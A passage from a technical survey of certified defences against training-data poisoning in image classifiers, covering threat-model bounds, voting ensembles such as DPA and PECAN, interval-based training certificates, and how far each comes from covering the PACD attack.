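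Lorenz and colleagues instead let the attacker alter every training image, but each pixel may change only slightly, and the number of images stays the same. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, add up the changes over the training set, so the attacker can concentrate them on one image or spread them over thousands.

A certificate can also combine these limits. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, by Evan Rose and Alina Oprea, sets separate limits on the number of altered samples, the change to each sample's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. The framework does not cover added or removed samples. Because a prediction might survive many small changes but only a few large ones, Rose and Oprea try to map all the combinations of limits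 under which the prediction stays the same, instead of reporting a single number.

A certificate can be much stronger if the user knows that part of the data is safe. The threshold in the linear model is the mean of all the training inputs, so an attacker who can alter only one class can move it by ε/2, while one who can alter both can move it by ε. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) distinguishes attackers who can poison any sample from those who can poison only one part of the data or only certain classes.

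Nobody can infer these limits from the data, so they have to come from outside knowledge. Records of where the samples came from can justify a limit on how many were altered. If an untrusted contributor supplied 300 images, he altered at most 300. A per-pixel limit is harder to justify, because someone who can replace an image file can change it by any amount. The usual argument is that the attacker will make changes too small for a reviewer to notice, but a reviewer who has never seen the original may miss larger changes too. A per-pixel limit is more natural for accidental errors, since a sensor's manufacturer may state its precision. *MIBP-Cert* (2024) includes measurement errors and data biases among the changes its certificates can cover.

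### Which training procedure?

The joint statement compares A(D) with A(D′), so the training set must determine the result of A. Ordinary training doesn't meet this requirement because it starts from random weights and processes the samples in random order.

One solution is to fix the randomness. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the initial weights, the order of the samples and settings such as the learning rate are the same for every D′. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) states that the guarantee therefore applies to one random seed. A developer who trains again with another seed needs a new certificate. The seed doesn't have to be secret, because the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows it. The 2026 paper also assumes that each poisoned sample replaces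 its original in the same training batch.

This last assumption makes no sense if the attacker can add or remove samples, because doing so shifts the position of every later sample. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the images by their pixel values and set the seed before training. The trained network then depends only on which samples the training set contains.

The alternative is to certify a vote, in which the developer trains many networks with fresh randomness and predicts the class that they return most often. The result can vary between runs, but the probability that a run returns a given class is a fixed function of the training data, just as p_A is a fixed function of the test image in ordinary smoothing. Hong and colleagues define their classifier this way, and add fresh noise to the training set before each run. The certificate covers only the vote, so a developer who deploys just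 one of the networks has no certificate for it.

A also includes every other choice that depends on the data. *Abstract Gradient Training* assumes that the attacker cannot influence the learning rate, the batch size or the number of updates. This assumption fails if the developer tunes them on a held-out part of the same scraped dataset, because poisoned data could change which settings the developer chooses. The same applies to σ and to the weight that MACER gives to the radius. The certificate would then have to treat the tuning as part of A. If the system includes a downloaded denoiser, the certificate has to assume that the attacker did not alter the denoiser and could not influence its training data.

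### Which data set is the reference?

The certificate covers training sets near a given set D. Hong and colleagues state their guarantee with D as the clean set. Training on any poisoned version within the bound gives the same class as training on the clean data. But the user has to compute the certificate from the only training set they have, which may already be poisoned.

The guarantee is still useful if d is symmetric. If the attacker changed the clean set by no more than B, the clean set is within B of the user's set, so a certificate computed around the user's set covers it. Levine and Feizi, for example, state their theorem for a training set T and a poisoned set U, but it depends only on how many samples differ between them, so the user can take the poisoned set as T and the clean one as U. If the attacker changed more than B, the certificate is still true, but it implies nothing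 about the model that clean data would have produced. Users cannot tell from their data alone which case applies.

When an attacker adds or removes samples, the certificate has to cover the reverse change. If the attacker removed samples, the clean set contains images that the user has never seen, so the user needs a certificate against additions. If the attacker only added samples, deleting them would restore the clean set, so a certificate against removals is enough. *Abstract Gradient Training* treats the removal of up to n samples as a separate case, because people may ask for their data to be deleted. The random-label attack on MNIST added about 600 digits, so a certificate that covers the removal of any 600 samples from the poisoned set would also cover the clean one.

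A defence can fail badly if it treats the data it holds as a clean reference. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) studies defenders who discard outliers before training a classifier to distinguish handwritten ones from sevens. If the defender has a clean reference for identifying outliers, the paper gives an approximate upper bound of 7% on the test error that any attack could cause. A more realistic defender computes the centre of each class from the poisoned data. With 30% poison, an attack that subverted the outlier removal raised this defender's test error to 40%. The paper could still certify this defence with 5% poison or less.

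### A floor for the clean radius, but no limit on the loss

Suppose a user has a possibly poisoned training set D_h, and the unknown clean set D_c is within B of it. Let R(D′) be the distance x can move before the model A(D′) changes its prediction. The user may want to know whether the clean model would also have been stable around x, and how much the poisoning reduced the radius.

A joint certificate with radius r covers every training set within B of D_h, including D_c. The clean model therefore also returns the same class everywhere within r of x, which means R(D_c) is at least r. Lorenz and colleagues point out that computing the exact worst case is infeasible, so their method may fail to certify a prediction that is stable. The true minimum radius over these training sets can thus be larger than r.

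The loss from poisoning is R(D_c) − R(D_h), so bounding it requires an upper bound on R(D_c), which depends on the largest R(D′) among all training sets within B. The joint certificate does not provide this bound, because its radius r depends on the smallest R(D′). Since D_h is one of the training sets it covers, r cannot be larger than R(D_h), the distance over which the user's own model is already stable.

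Both limits are easy to calculate in the one-dimensional linear model. Suppose a negative test point is 0.3 below the threshold that the user's model learned, and the attacker could have moved each negative training point by up to ε = 0.2. This can move the threshold by at most ε/2, or 0.1, so the clean threshold was within 0.1 of the observed one. For a point that both models classify correctly,

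R(D_h) − ε/2 ≤ R(D_c) ≤ R(D_h) + ε/2,

and the clean radius was between 0.2 and 0.4. The joint certificate has a radius of 0.2. Poisoning removed at most 0.1, a quarter of the largest possible clean radius, but it may have removed nothing or even increased the radius. If the observed radius were only 0.05, there would be no floor at all, because the clean model might have misclassified the point.

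The calculation assumes that the attack did not reverse the order of the class means. The attacker can move the mean of the negative class by at most ε, so if the two means are more than ε apart in the user's data, they were in the same order in the clean data. This check depends on ε, which the user cannot verify. If the attacker moved the points by up to 0.4, the clean radius could have been anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, and the supposed floor of 0.2 would be too high.

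The point at 0.10 in the earlier example fits this description. Its radius is 0.4 under the clean threshold of 0.5 and 0.3 under the poisoned threshold of 0.4. But a user who has only the poisoned data would calculate the same range if no attack had taken place.

Poisoning also shrinks the joint certificate. The joint radius at this point would be 0.3 if computed from the clean data, which is the clean radius of 0.4 less the 0.1 by which the threshold might move. It is 0.2 when computed from the poisoned data. Both certificates are correct, but the second is smaller because the attacker has already moved the threshold by ε/2 towards the point, and the user, who does not know which way it moved, has to allow for another ε/2.

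Someone who still has the clean data can use it to certify in advance that no attack within the budget can reduce the radius from 0.4 to less than 0.3. This would help a developer decide how much protection a dataset needs before sharing it or letting other people edit it, but it does not help someone who receives the data afterwards.

### Where could an upper limit come from?

A user with only the held data can attack the held model to find an upper limit on R(D_h), but that limit may not apply to the clean model. A successful attack finds a nearby image that the held model puts in a different class, and the clean model may classify that image correctly. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mehra and colleagues at σ = 0.25, direct attacks on ships needed a mean distance of 0.13 against the poisoned networks and 1.75 against the clean ones. Anyone who took 0.13 as a limit on the clean distance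 would have been wrong by a factor of 13.

An upper limit on the clean radius requires an input z that every model within the bound puts in a different class from x. A second joint certificate, computed at z, would show this. If its radius is r_z, the clean model's prediction must change within a distance ‖z − x‖ − r_z of x. In the linear example, all the thresholds the user has to consider classify every input above 0.5 as positive, so the clean radius at 0.10 is at most 0.4, as before. For photographs, the nearest image with a suitable certificate could be so far away that the limit would be of little use.

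For a smoothed classifier, the user could instead try to limit the effect of poisoning on p_A. Suppose a proof established that no poison within the bound changes p_A by more than 0.05, and the user's model has p_A = 0.95 at σ = 0.5, which gives a certified radius of 0.82. The clean p_A was between 0.90 and 1, so the clean certified radius was at least 0.64. Because Φ⁻¹ grows without limit as p_A approaches 1, the only upper limit on the clean radius is the 1.91 imposed by sampling with 100,000 noisy copies. Something close to this example happened to the MNIST eights. Even a fairly tight limit on the change in p_A could therefore leave the loss of radius almost unknown for the images that had the most to lose.

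### What bound would cover PACD?

The table gives the bound B that a certificate would need in order to cover PACD's attack on the CIFAR-10 ships and its version for single test images, depending on how the certificate measures changes to the data.

| Measure of change | Attack on a class | Attack on a single image |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any colour value | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Number of altered images | 4,500 (a tenth of the data) | 500 |
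| Number of images in one set but not the other | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Euclidean length of the change to the whole dataset | Up to 112 | Up to 74 |

A certificate that assumes only a limit on the number of altered images cannot be useful against the attack on a class. An attacker who may change 4,500 images arbitrarily could relabel every ship as an airplane. No training procedure that learns its classes only from this dataset could then recognize ships, so no certification method could guarantee a prediction of "ship" for every training set within that limit. This argument does not apply to the attack on a single image, which leaves most of the class untouched.

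Euclidean length is a poor measure of the poisoning because thousands of tiny changes add up to a large total. Suppose a developer smooths over the training data by training many networks, each on a copy with Gaussian noise added to every image, and taking a vote among them. Even if 100,000 networks all agreed, the certified radius would be only about 3.8 times the standard deviation of the noise. A radius of 112 would therefore require noise with a standard deviation of about 29, on images whose colour values run from 0 to 1.

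A limit of 0.03 on the change to each colour value permits every change that PACD makes but rules out replacing or relabelling whole images. If the limit applies to the entire training set, the certificate also covers attackers who alter the other nine classes, so it could be stronger if the user knew that only the pictures of ships came from an untrusted source.

A bound that matches the attack can still be too large for a useful certificate. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, changing the images of one class by 0.03 per colour value could move the decision boundary by as much as 0.83. In that worst case, a test image would need an observed radius above 0.83 to have any floor. At σ = 0.25, that requires a p_A above 99.95%. The ships that the clean networks certified had a mean radius of 0.61. A deep network may respond quite differently to the same changes, and the certificate would have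 to include a proof of how far the network's predictions can move.

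## How close do existing methods come to covering the training data?

Existing methods can guarantee that a prediction will not change if an attacker alters a small share of the training images or, for very small models, alters every image by a tiny amount. None has been shown to give a useful guarantee against an attack as large as PACD on a network that classifies photographs. Some of these methods train many networks on different parts or noisy copies of the data and take a vote. Others train a single network and track all the weights the attacker could have caused it to learn.

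### Voting over noisy labels

Randomized smoothing works on training labels much as it does on images. The developer flips each label at random with a fixed probability and trains a classifier on the result. The smoothed prediction is the class that classifiers trained this way return most often. Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed this defence in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020).

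Suppose there are two classes and the developer flips each label with probability 0.1. If the attacker flips one label, the share of noisy datasets in which that label matches the original falls from 90% to 10%. In the worst case, class A gets its votes from the datasets where the label matches. A is certain to keep its majority only if it had more than 94.4% of the votes before the attack, by the same reasoning as for images. For two flipped labels, it needs more than 99.4%. With a flipping probability of 0.4, the thresholds are only 67% and 70%, but the classifiers then learn from labels that are wrong 40% of the time.

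Rosenfeld and colleagues use linear regression, for which they can bound the vote efficiently. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) points out that the method therefore applies only to linear models. It also covers only changes to labels, and PACD doesn't change labels.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) needs no noise. A fixed rule assigns each training image to one of many partitions based on its pixel values. The developer trains one network on each partition, and the networks vote. An attacker who adds or removes one image changes one partition, and therefore at most one vote.

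If class A has n_A votes and the runner-up B has n_B, each corrupted partition can reduce A's lead by at most two, by moving a vote from A to B. The prediction is therefore safe from any attack that corrupts up to

⌊(n_A − n_B − t)/2⌋

partitions, where t is 1 if a tie would go to B and 0 if it would go to A. The brackets mean rounding down. The guarantee is deterministic, so it has no error probability α.

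More partitions allow a larger lead in votes, but leave less data for each network. In a comparison on MNIST, Sosnin and colleagues used published results for a DPA ensemble of 3,000 networks, each trained on about 20 of the 60,000 training images. If the attacker can change only labels, the networks can share features learned from all the images without using their labels, which makes such small partitions more practical.

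### Adding a certificate for the test image

DPA assumes that the attacker does not change the test image. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) removes this assumption by certifying each network's prediction before the vote. Its certifier propagates bounds through the network, like the certifiers that the random-label attack targets. A network abstains if its prediction is not certified, and the joint certificate counts every abstention as a vote that the attacker could win.

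Suppose a developer trains 50 networks on separate partitions of the training data. For a test image x, 38 of them certify class A at radius r, so each of the 38 returns A for every image within r of x. The other 12 count as votes against A. If an attacker corrupts the partitions of 12 networks that voted for A, A still wins by 26 votes to 24, even if the attacker also changes x by less than r. Corrupting a thirteenth would produce a tie.

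Twelve corrupted partitions correspond to 12 added or removed images but only six altered ones, because altering an image's pixels can move it to another partition and so affect two votes.

The example also shows a trade-off between the two kinds of protection. Without poisoning, the vote needs only 26 of the 50 networks to agree, so its certified radius is the 26th largest of the networks' radii for class A. The joint radius against 12 corrupted partitions is the 38th largest.

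Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the malware-detection dataset EMBER, and computing a certificate took seconds. PECAN reduced the average success rate of BadNets, an attack that plants a small patch as a trigger, from 90.24% to 0.67%. Against an attack that disguises malware as harmless software, it reduced the rate from 66.37% to 2.19%. These results apply only to the two attacks tested, whereas the certificate covers every attack within its limits.

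PECAN uses deterministic certificates, but smoothed networks could supply the radii if a small chance of error is acceptable. To keep the total error probability at 0.001, each of the 50 networks would need an α of 0.00002. With 100,000 noisy copies and σ = 0.25, the smaller α would lower the largest possible radius only from 0.95 to 0.92. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image would take 50 times as long, or about 12 minutes at the speed Cohen and colleagues reported. The greater drawback would be lower accuracy, because each network would learn to classify noisy images from a fiftieth of the data.

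### Why PACD leaves the vote with no guarantee

PACD's main attack on CIFAR-10 poisons all 4,500 ship images in a training set of 45,000. Splitting the set into 50 partitions puts about 90 poisoned ships in each, so all 50 partitions are poisoned, while the certificate in the example allows for only 12. The certificate counts a network as compromised if any of its training images has changed, however slightly. The vote might still be correct, because a network trained on slightly altered ships may classify x as before.

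Using more partitions does not solve the problem. Altering 4,500 images counts as 9,000 changes, so class A would need a lead of at least 18,000 votes. That requires at least 18,000 networks, which would leave each with no more than two or three training images.

PACD's attack on a single test image alters 500 training images, which counts as 1,000 changes. An ensemble of 3,000 networks could withstand it if about 2,500 of them voted for the right class, but each network would have only 15 images to learn ten classes from. Zhang and colleagues cite a conjecture implying that DPA is close to optimal for large ensembles when the attacker cannot change the test input. If the conjecture is right, a better way of dividing the data would not help much.

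A developer who knows where the images came from could put each supplier's images in a separate partition. A malicious supplier would then control only one vote, no matter how many images it altered. This would help if many suppliers had each provided pictures of ships, but if one supplier had provided them all, the other networks would have no pictures of ships to train on.

### How many labels does it take to change one vote?

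DPA's certificate assumes that a single flipped label can change a network's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate the smallest number of flipped labels that would switch each network's vote to each class. They then find the combination of switched votes that changes the majority with the fewest flipped labels. They show that this version of the knapsack problem can be solved in polynomial time.

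In the example with 38 votes to 12, suppose every network that votes for A needs at least five flipped labels before it switches to B. If ties go to B, the attacker has to switch 13 networks, which takes at least 65 flips. The certificate therefore covers 64 flips, compared with 12 under DPA's assumption. If some networks are easier to switch than others, the calculation assumes the attacker starts with those.

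On CIFAR-10, the method with ten partitions certified up to 26.5% more label flips for the median test image than the older certificate did with 1,000. Strong certificates against label flips may therefore not require thousands of partitions. With ten, each network can train on a tenth of the data instead of a thousandth.

The exact result holds for infinitely wide networks, whose training is equivalent to a simpler technique called a kernel method. Mohgaonkar and colleagues can therefore calculate the effect of a flipped label without following each training step. They say their method is the first exact poisoning certificate for neural networks that scales to common image benchmarks, whereas its predecessor could handle only a few hundred training points. For networks of ordinary width, they use the looser gradient-based bounds of Sosnin and colleagues.

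Their method does not cover PACD, which leaves the labels correct. But a similar calculation for small pixel changes would address the main weakness of voting. If we could prove that ninety slightly altered ships could not change a network's vote, that network would no longer count as lost. The proof would have to track the effect of those changes through training.

### Voting over random samples and noisy images

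A developer can train each network on a random sample of the data instead of a fixed partition. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni) combines this with random changes to pixel values and labels. Its certificate covers attacks that change a limited number of features by any amount. Lorenz and colleagues note that the method requires training about 1,000 networks.

The guarantee is probabilistic because the trained networks are a random sample. If the developer reuses them for many test images, the chances of error add up, so the developer must use a stricter α for each prediction or train new networks periodically. Fixed partitions avoid this problem.

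*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adds Gaussian noise to the whole training set. To issue a certificate, the developer must know limits on the trigger's size and the number of poisoned images. As in Hong and colleagues' defence, the noise has to cover the combined length of all the changes, which can reach about 112 for PACD's attack on the ships.

In October 2026, *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* combined random sampling with noise on the images, the labels and the test input. An f-divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, in this case the distributions of the networks' noisy training samples with and without the attack. If the attack can change the distribution only slightly, it can change only a small share of the networks' votes.

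Suppose a network's training sample contains s poisoned images, each changed by a length of at most ε_f, and the attacker also changes the test image by at most ε_te. With Gaussian noise, the effect depends on the combined length

√(s·ε_f² + ε_te²).

If all 10,000 networks agree and α = 0.001, this length can be up to about 1.60 at σ = 0.5. The table shows how much of it remains for the test image if every sample contains the same number of poisoned images and ε_f = 1.

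| Poisoned images in each sample | Largest certified change to the test image |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | None |

The number varies from sample to sample, so the full calculation averages over the possible values. The same votes can show that a prediction withstands many poisoned images with no trigger, or fewer with a trigger.

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 networks for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. For the task of telling ones from sevens, they allowed changes of length 1 to both the poisoned images and the test image. With 2% of the training images poisoned, their method certified more than 45% of the test images, while RAB certified nothing useful once more than 0.5% were poisoned. But a classifier that gives the same answer for every image would be certifiably right on about half of them. When the attacker could also change labels, the method certified some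 predictions on this task with up to 3.5% of the data poisoned, although label noise helped only on two-class problems.

On MNIST, the certificate covered many more poisoned images when each image could change by a length of at most 1 than when there was no limit. This advantage almost disappeared at a length of 2, and PACD's MNIST budget is larger still, at 2.8.

Without that limit, the certificate depends on samples that contain no poison. If a tenth of the data is poisoned, a random sample of k images is clean with probability 0.9ᵏ. This exceeds one half only if k is six or less, and six images cannot include all ten classes.

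More noise could make the limit useful again, but it would make the images unrecognizable. Suppose each network trains on 100 CIFAR-10 images, ten of them poisoned with PACD perturbations of the full length, 1.66. Even if all 1,000 networks agreed, a useful limit would require noise with a standard deviation of about 2.1, on images whose colour values run from 0 to 1. Rose and Oprea used 0.35 in one of their CIFAR-10 experiments.

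### Carrying bounds through training

The other family of methods needs no vote. In *FullCert*, Lorenz and colleagues replace every pixel in the training set with an interval that contains all the values the attacker could have given it. They then train on intervals instead of single numbers, so every weight ends up with an interval that contains all the values the attacker could have caused it to take. To certify a prediction, they also replace the test image's pixels with intervals and check that the correct class gets the highest score in every case.

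The difficulty is that the intervals grow with every step, even when the true range of a weight does not. For example, a model with one weight θ might learn a number u that the attacker can change by up to ε. With a learning rate of 0.1, each training step replaces θ with θ − 0.1(θ − u). Training moves θ towards u, so the true range of θ settles at ε on either side of the original u.

Interval arithmetic treats the two θs in this formula as if they could take different values at the same time. Subtracting one interval from another adds their half-widths, so subtracting the gradient always makes the interval for θ wider.

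| Training steps | True half-width of the range of θ | Half-width from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65ε | 1.6ε |
| 50 | 0.99ε | 116ε |
| 100 | 1.00ε | 13,780ε |

In this case, rewriting the step as 0.9θ + 0.1u solves the problem because θ then appears only once. This simple fix isn't available for a deep network, where each gradient depends on many of the weights.

Lorenz and colleagues also show that their proof of convergence fails once the interval for a weight contains its optimal value. The gradient could then point in either direction, and further training may widen the interval without improving the model. They conclude that training should use few steps and that a small learning rate helps keep the interval from reaching the optimum too soon. These aims conflict, and in one of their tests a large learning rate gave slightly better certificates, probably because training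 needed fewer steps.

Their largest experiment trained a three-layer network on 9,831 MNIST images of ones and sevens. The attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.0001 in both the training and test images. The network was certifiably right on 60% of the test images when training started from random weights, and on more when it started from a network already trained on 100 clean images.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one step on a 255-step brightness scale. An ordinary image file cannot store a change that small, so this certificate covers tiny numerical errors but no edit to a stored image. PACD's MNIST budget is 1,000 times as large.

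On a simpler dataset of two-dimensional points, the certified accuracy of two-layer networks fell from 84% at ε = 0.0001 to 37% at ε = 0.1. The results at ε = 0.1 varied widely with the initial weights. Lorenz and colleagues say the main limitation is the loose intervals and suggest that more precise bounds could help. *MIBP-Cert*, a later method, solves an optimization problem at each training step instead of using plain interval arithmetic.

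### Limiting the poison in each batch

*FullCert* lets the attacker alter every training image. Sosnin and colleagues instead let the attacker alter only n images in each training batch. For each weight, they calculate how much altering each image could change the weight's gradient, add up the n largest changes, and divide by the batch size, so n altered images have less effect in a larger batch. To cover attackers who can change an image by any amount, they cap how much any one image can contribute to the gradient.

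The calculation is still too pessimistic because it chooses the worst n images separately for each weight, whereas a real attack must use the same poisoned images for all of them. Sosnin and colleagues make it less pessimistic by also computing linear bounds, which work better than intervals in deeper networks, and keeping whichever bound is tighter. The procedure typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

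In their comparison on MNIST with flipped labels, their method beat that of Rosenfeld and colleagues only when few labels were flipped. It never beat DPA, although DPA needed 3,000 networks.

They certified larger networks by covering only the last stage of training. In one experiment, they trained a network with two convolutional layers to recognize abnormal retinal scans, without images of one disease. They then fine-tuned its final layers on batches of 6,000 images, half of which showed that disease. The certificate showed that fine-tuning would leave the network more accurate than before unless the attacker changed about 500 images per batch by more than 0.02 per pixel.

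That attack is much closer in size to PACD than anything in *FullCert*. It changes about 8% of each batch by 0.02, while PACD changes 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images by up to 0.03. But the certificate assumes that the earlier layers were trained on clean data, and the task has only two classes. The certificate also bounds accuracy, and it gives much weaker protection when the attacker can change the test images too. Even without poisoning, a change of 0.009 per pixel at test time brought the certified accuracy below 50%.

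Sosnin and colleagues' other large experiment used PilotNet, which predicts steering angles from road images using four convolutional layers and several fully connected ones. They again certified only the fine-tuning of the fully connected layers, against an attacker who slightly changes the recorded steering angles. They acknowledge that useful bounds often require larger batches or less training than usual, and that problems with many classes are harder than those with two.

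In *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), Sosnin and colleagues apply the same approach to data deletion and privacy guarantees, and use mixed-integer programming to tighten the bounds. They describe *FullCert* and *MIBP-Cert* as more limited versions of the approach, and suggest combining the approach with voting. This could provide the missing proof that a few slightly altered images in a partition cannot change its network's vote.

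### Exact certificates for very small models

Most of the looseness comes from bounding one training step at a time. In February 2026, Sosnin and colleagues avoided this looseness by writing the poisoned data, every training step and the final test as one mixed-integer optimization problem. The solution is the worst possible attack, so the certificate is exact for the chosen initial weights and data order.

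As it runs, the solver tracks the damage done by the strongest attack it has found and a proven upper limit on the damage any attack could do. When the two are equal, the result is exact. If time runs out first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate. PACD measures the damage done by the attacks it finds but doesn't provide an upper limit.

The models in these experiments have a single linear layer, and the datasets have between 80 and 320 training samples. On a dataset with 100 samples, the solver proved its answer optimal within an hour only when the attacker could flip fewer than six labels. With more flips, it gave a valid but possibly loose bound. The older step-by-step methods, however, certified 0% accuracy in all these settings, partly because a single poisoned sample has more influence in a small dataset.

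### Can any of these methods limit the loss of radius?

These methods certify that a label stays the same or correct, or that accuracy stays above some level, but none bounds how much an attack has reduced the smoothing radius. PECAN and the f-divergence framework can also certify a distance for the test image. That distance may be a lower bound on the clean model's radius, but it does not limit how much of that radius an attack can remove.

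The weight intervals could in principle provide such a limit. A developer would train one network with fixed Gaussian noise added to the training data and compute an interval for each weight. The developer would then take many noisy copies of a test image and check each against all the networks within those intervals. Some copies would provably get class A from every network, others would provably get another class from every network, and the rest would remain undecided.

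Suppose 90% of the copies always get class A, 4% never do, and 6% are undecided. The clean network's p_A then lies between 0.90 and 0.96, apart from sampling error, so its certified radius at σ = 0.25 lies between about 0.32 and 0.44. If the developer's own network has a radius of 0.35, poisoning reduced it by at most 0.09.

This is only a sketch, and it would need much tighter bounds than current methods provide. If the intervals are wide, most copies will be undecided and the limits will be useless. The upper limit would also remain weak for images whose clean p_A could be close to 1.

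The table compares the methods. The last column refers to PACD's attack on a whole class.

| Method | Training changes covered | Test-time changes covered | Type of guarantee | Scale shown | Would it cover PACD? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing (Rosenfeld) | Flipped labels | None | Probabilistic, according to Lorenz and colleagues | Linear models | No, PACD keeps the labels |
| DPA | A limited number of added, removed or altered images | None | Deterministic | 3,000 networks on MNIST | No, poison reaches too many partitions |
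| PECAN | Same as DPA | Yes | Deterministic | MNIST, CIFAR-10 and malware data | No, for the same reason |
| Exact label certificates for ensembles | Flipped labels | None | Deterministic, exact for infinitely wide networks | CIFAR-10 with ten partitions | No, PACD keeps the labels |
| BagFlip | A limited number of changed features or labels | Yes | Probabilistic | About 1,000 networks | No, PACD can change every pixel |
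| RAB | Limited total length of all changes | Yes | Probabilistic | MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Only with far too much noise |
| f-divergence framework | Limited number of images, size of change and label changes | Yes | Probabilistic | 10,000 networks on MNIST, 1,000 on CIFAR-10 | In principle, but not usefully with a tenth of the data poisoned |
| FullCert | Small changes to every pixel of every image | Yes | Deterministic | Three-layer network, 9,831 images, changes of 0.0001 | In principle, but the budget shown is 1,000 times too small on MNIST |
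| Gradient-based bounds | Limited number of images per batch, with small or unlimited changes | Yes | Deterministic | Fine-tuning the last layers of convolutional networks | In principle, but not shown for full training or ten classes |
| Exact mixed-integer certificates | Limited number of samples, with small or unlimited changes | Possible, but not tested | Deterministic and exact if the solver finishes | One linear layer, 80 to 320 samples | In principle, but only for tiny models |
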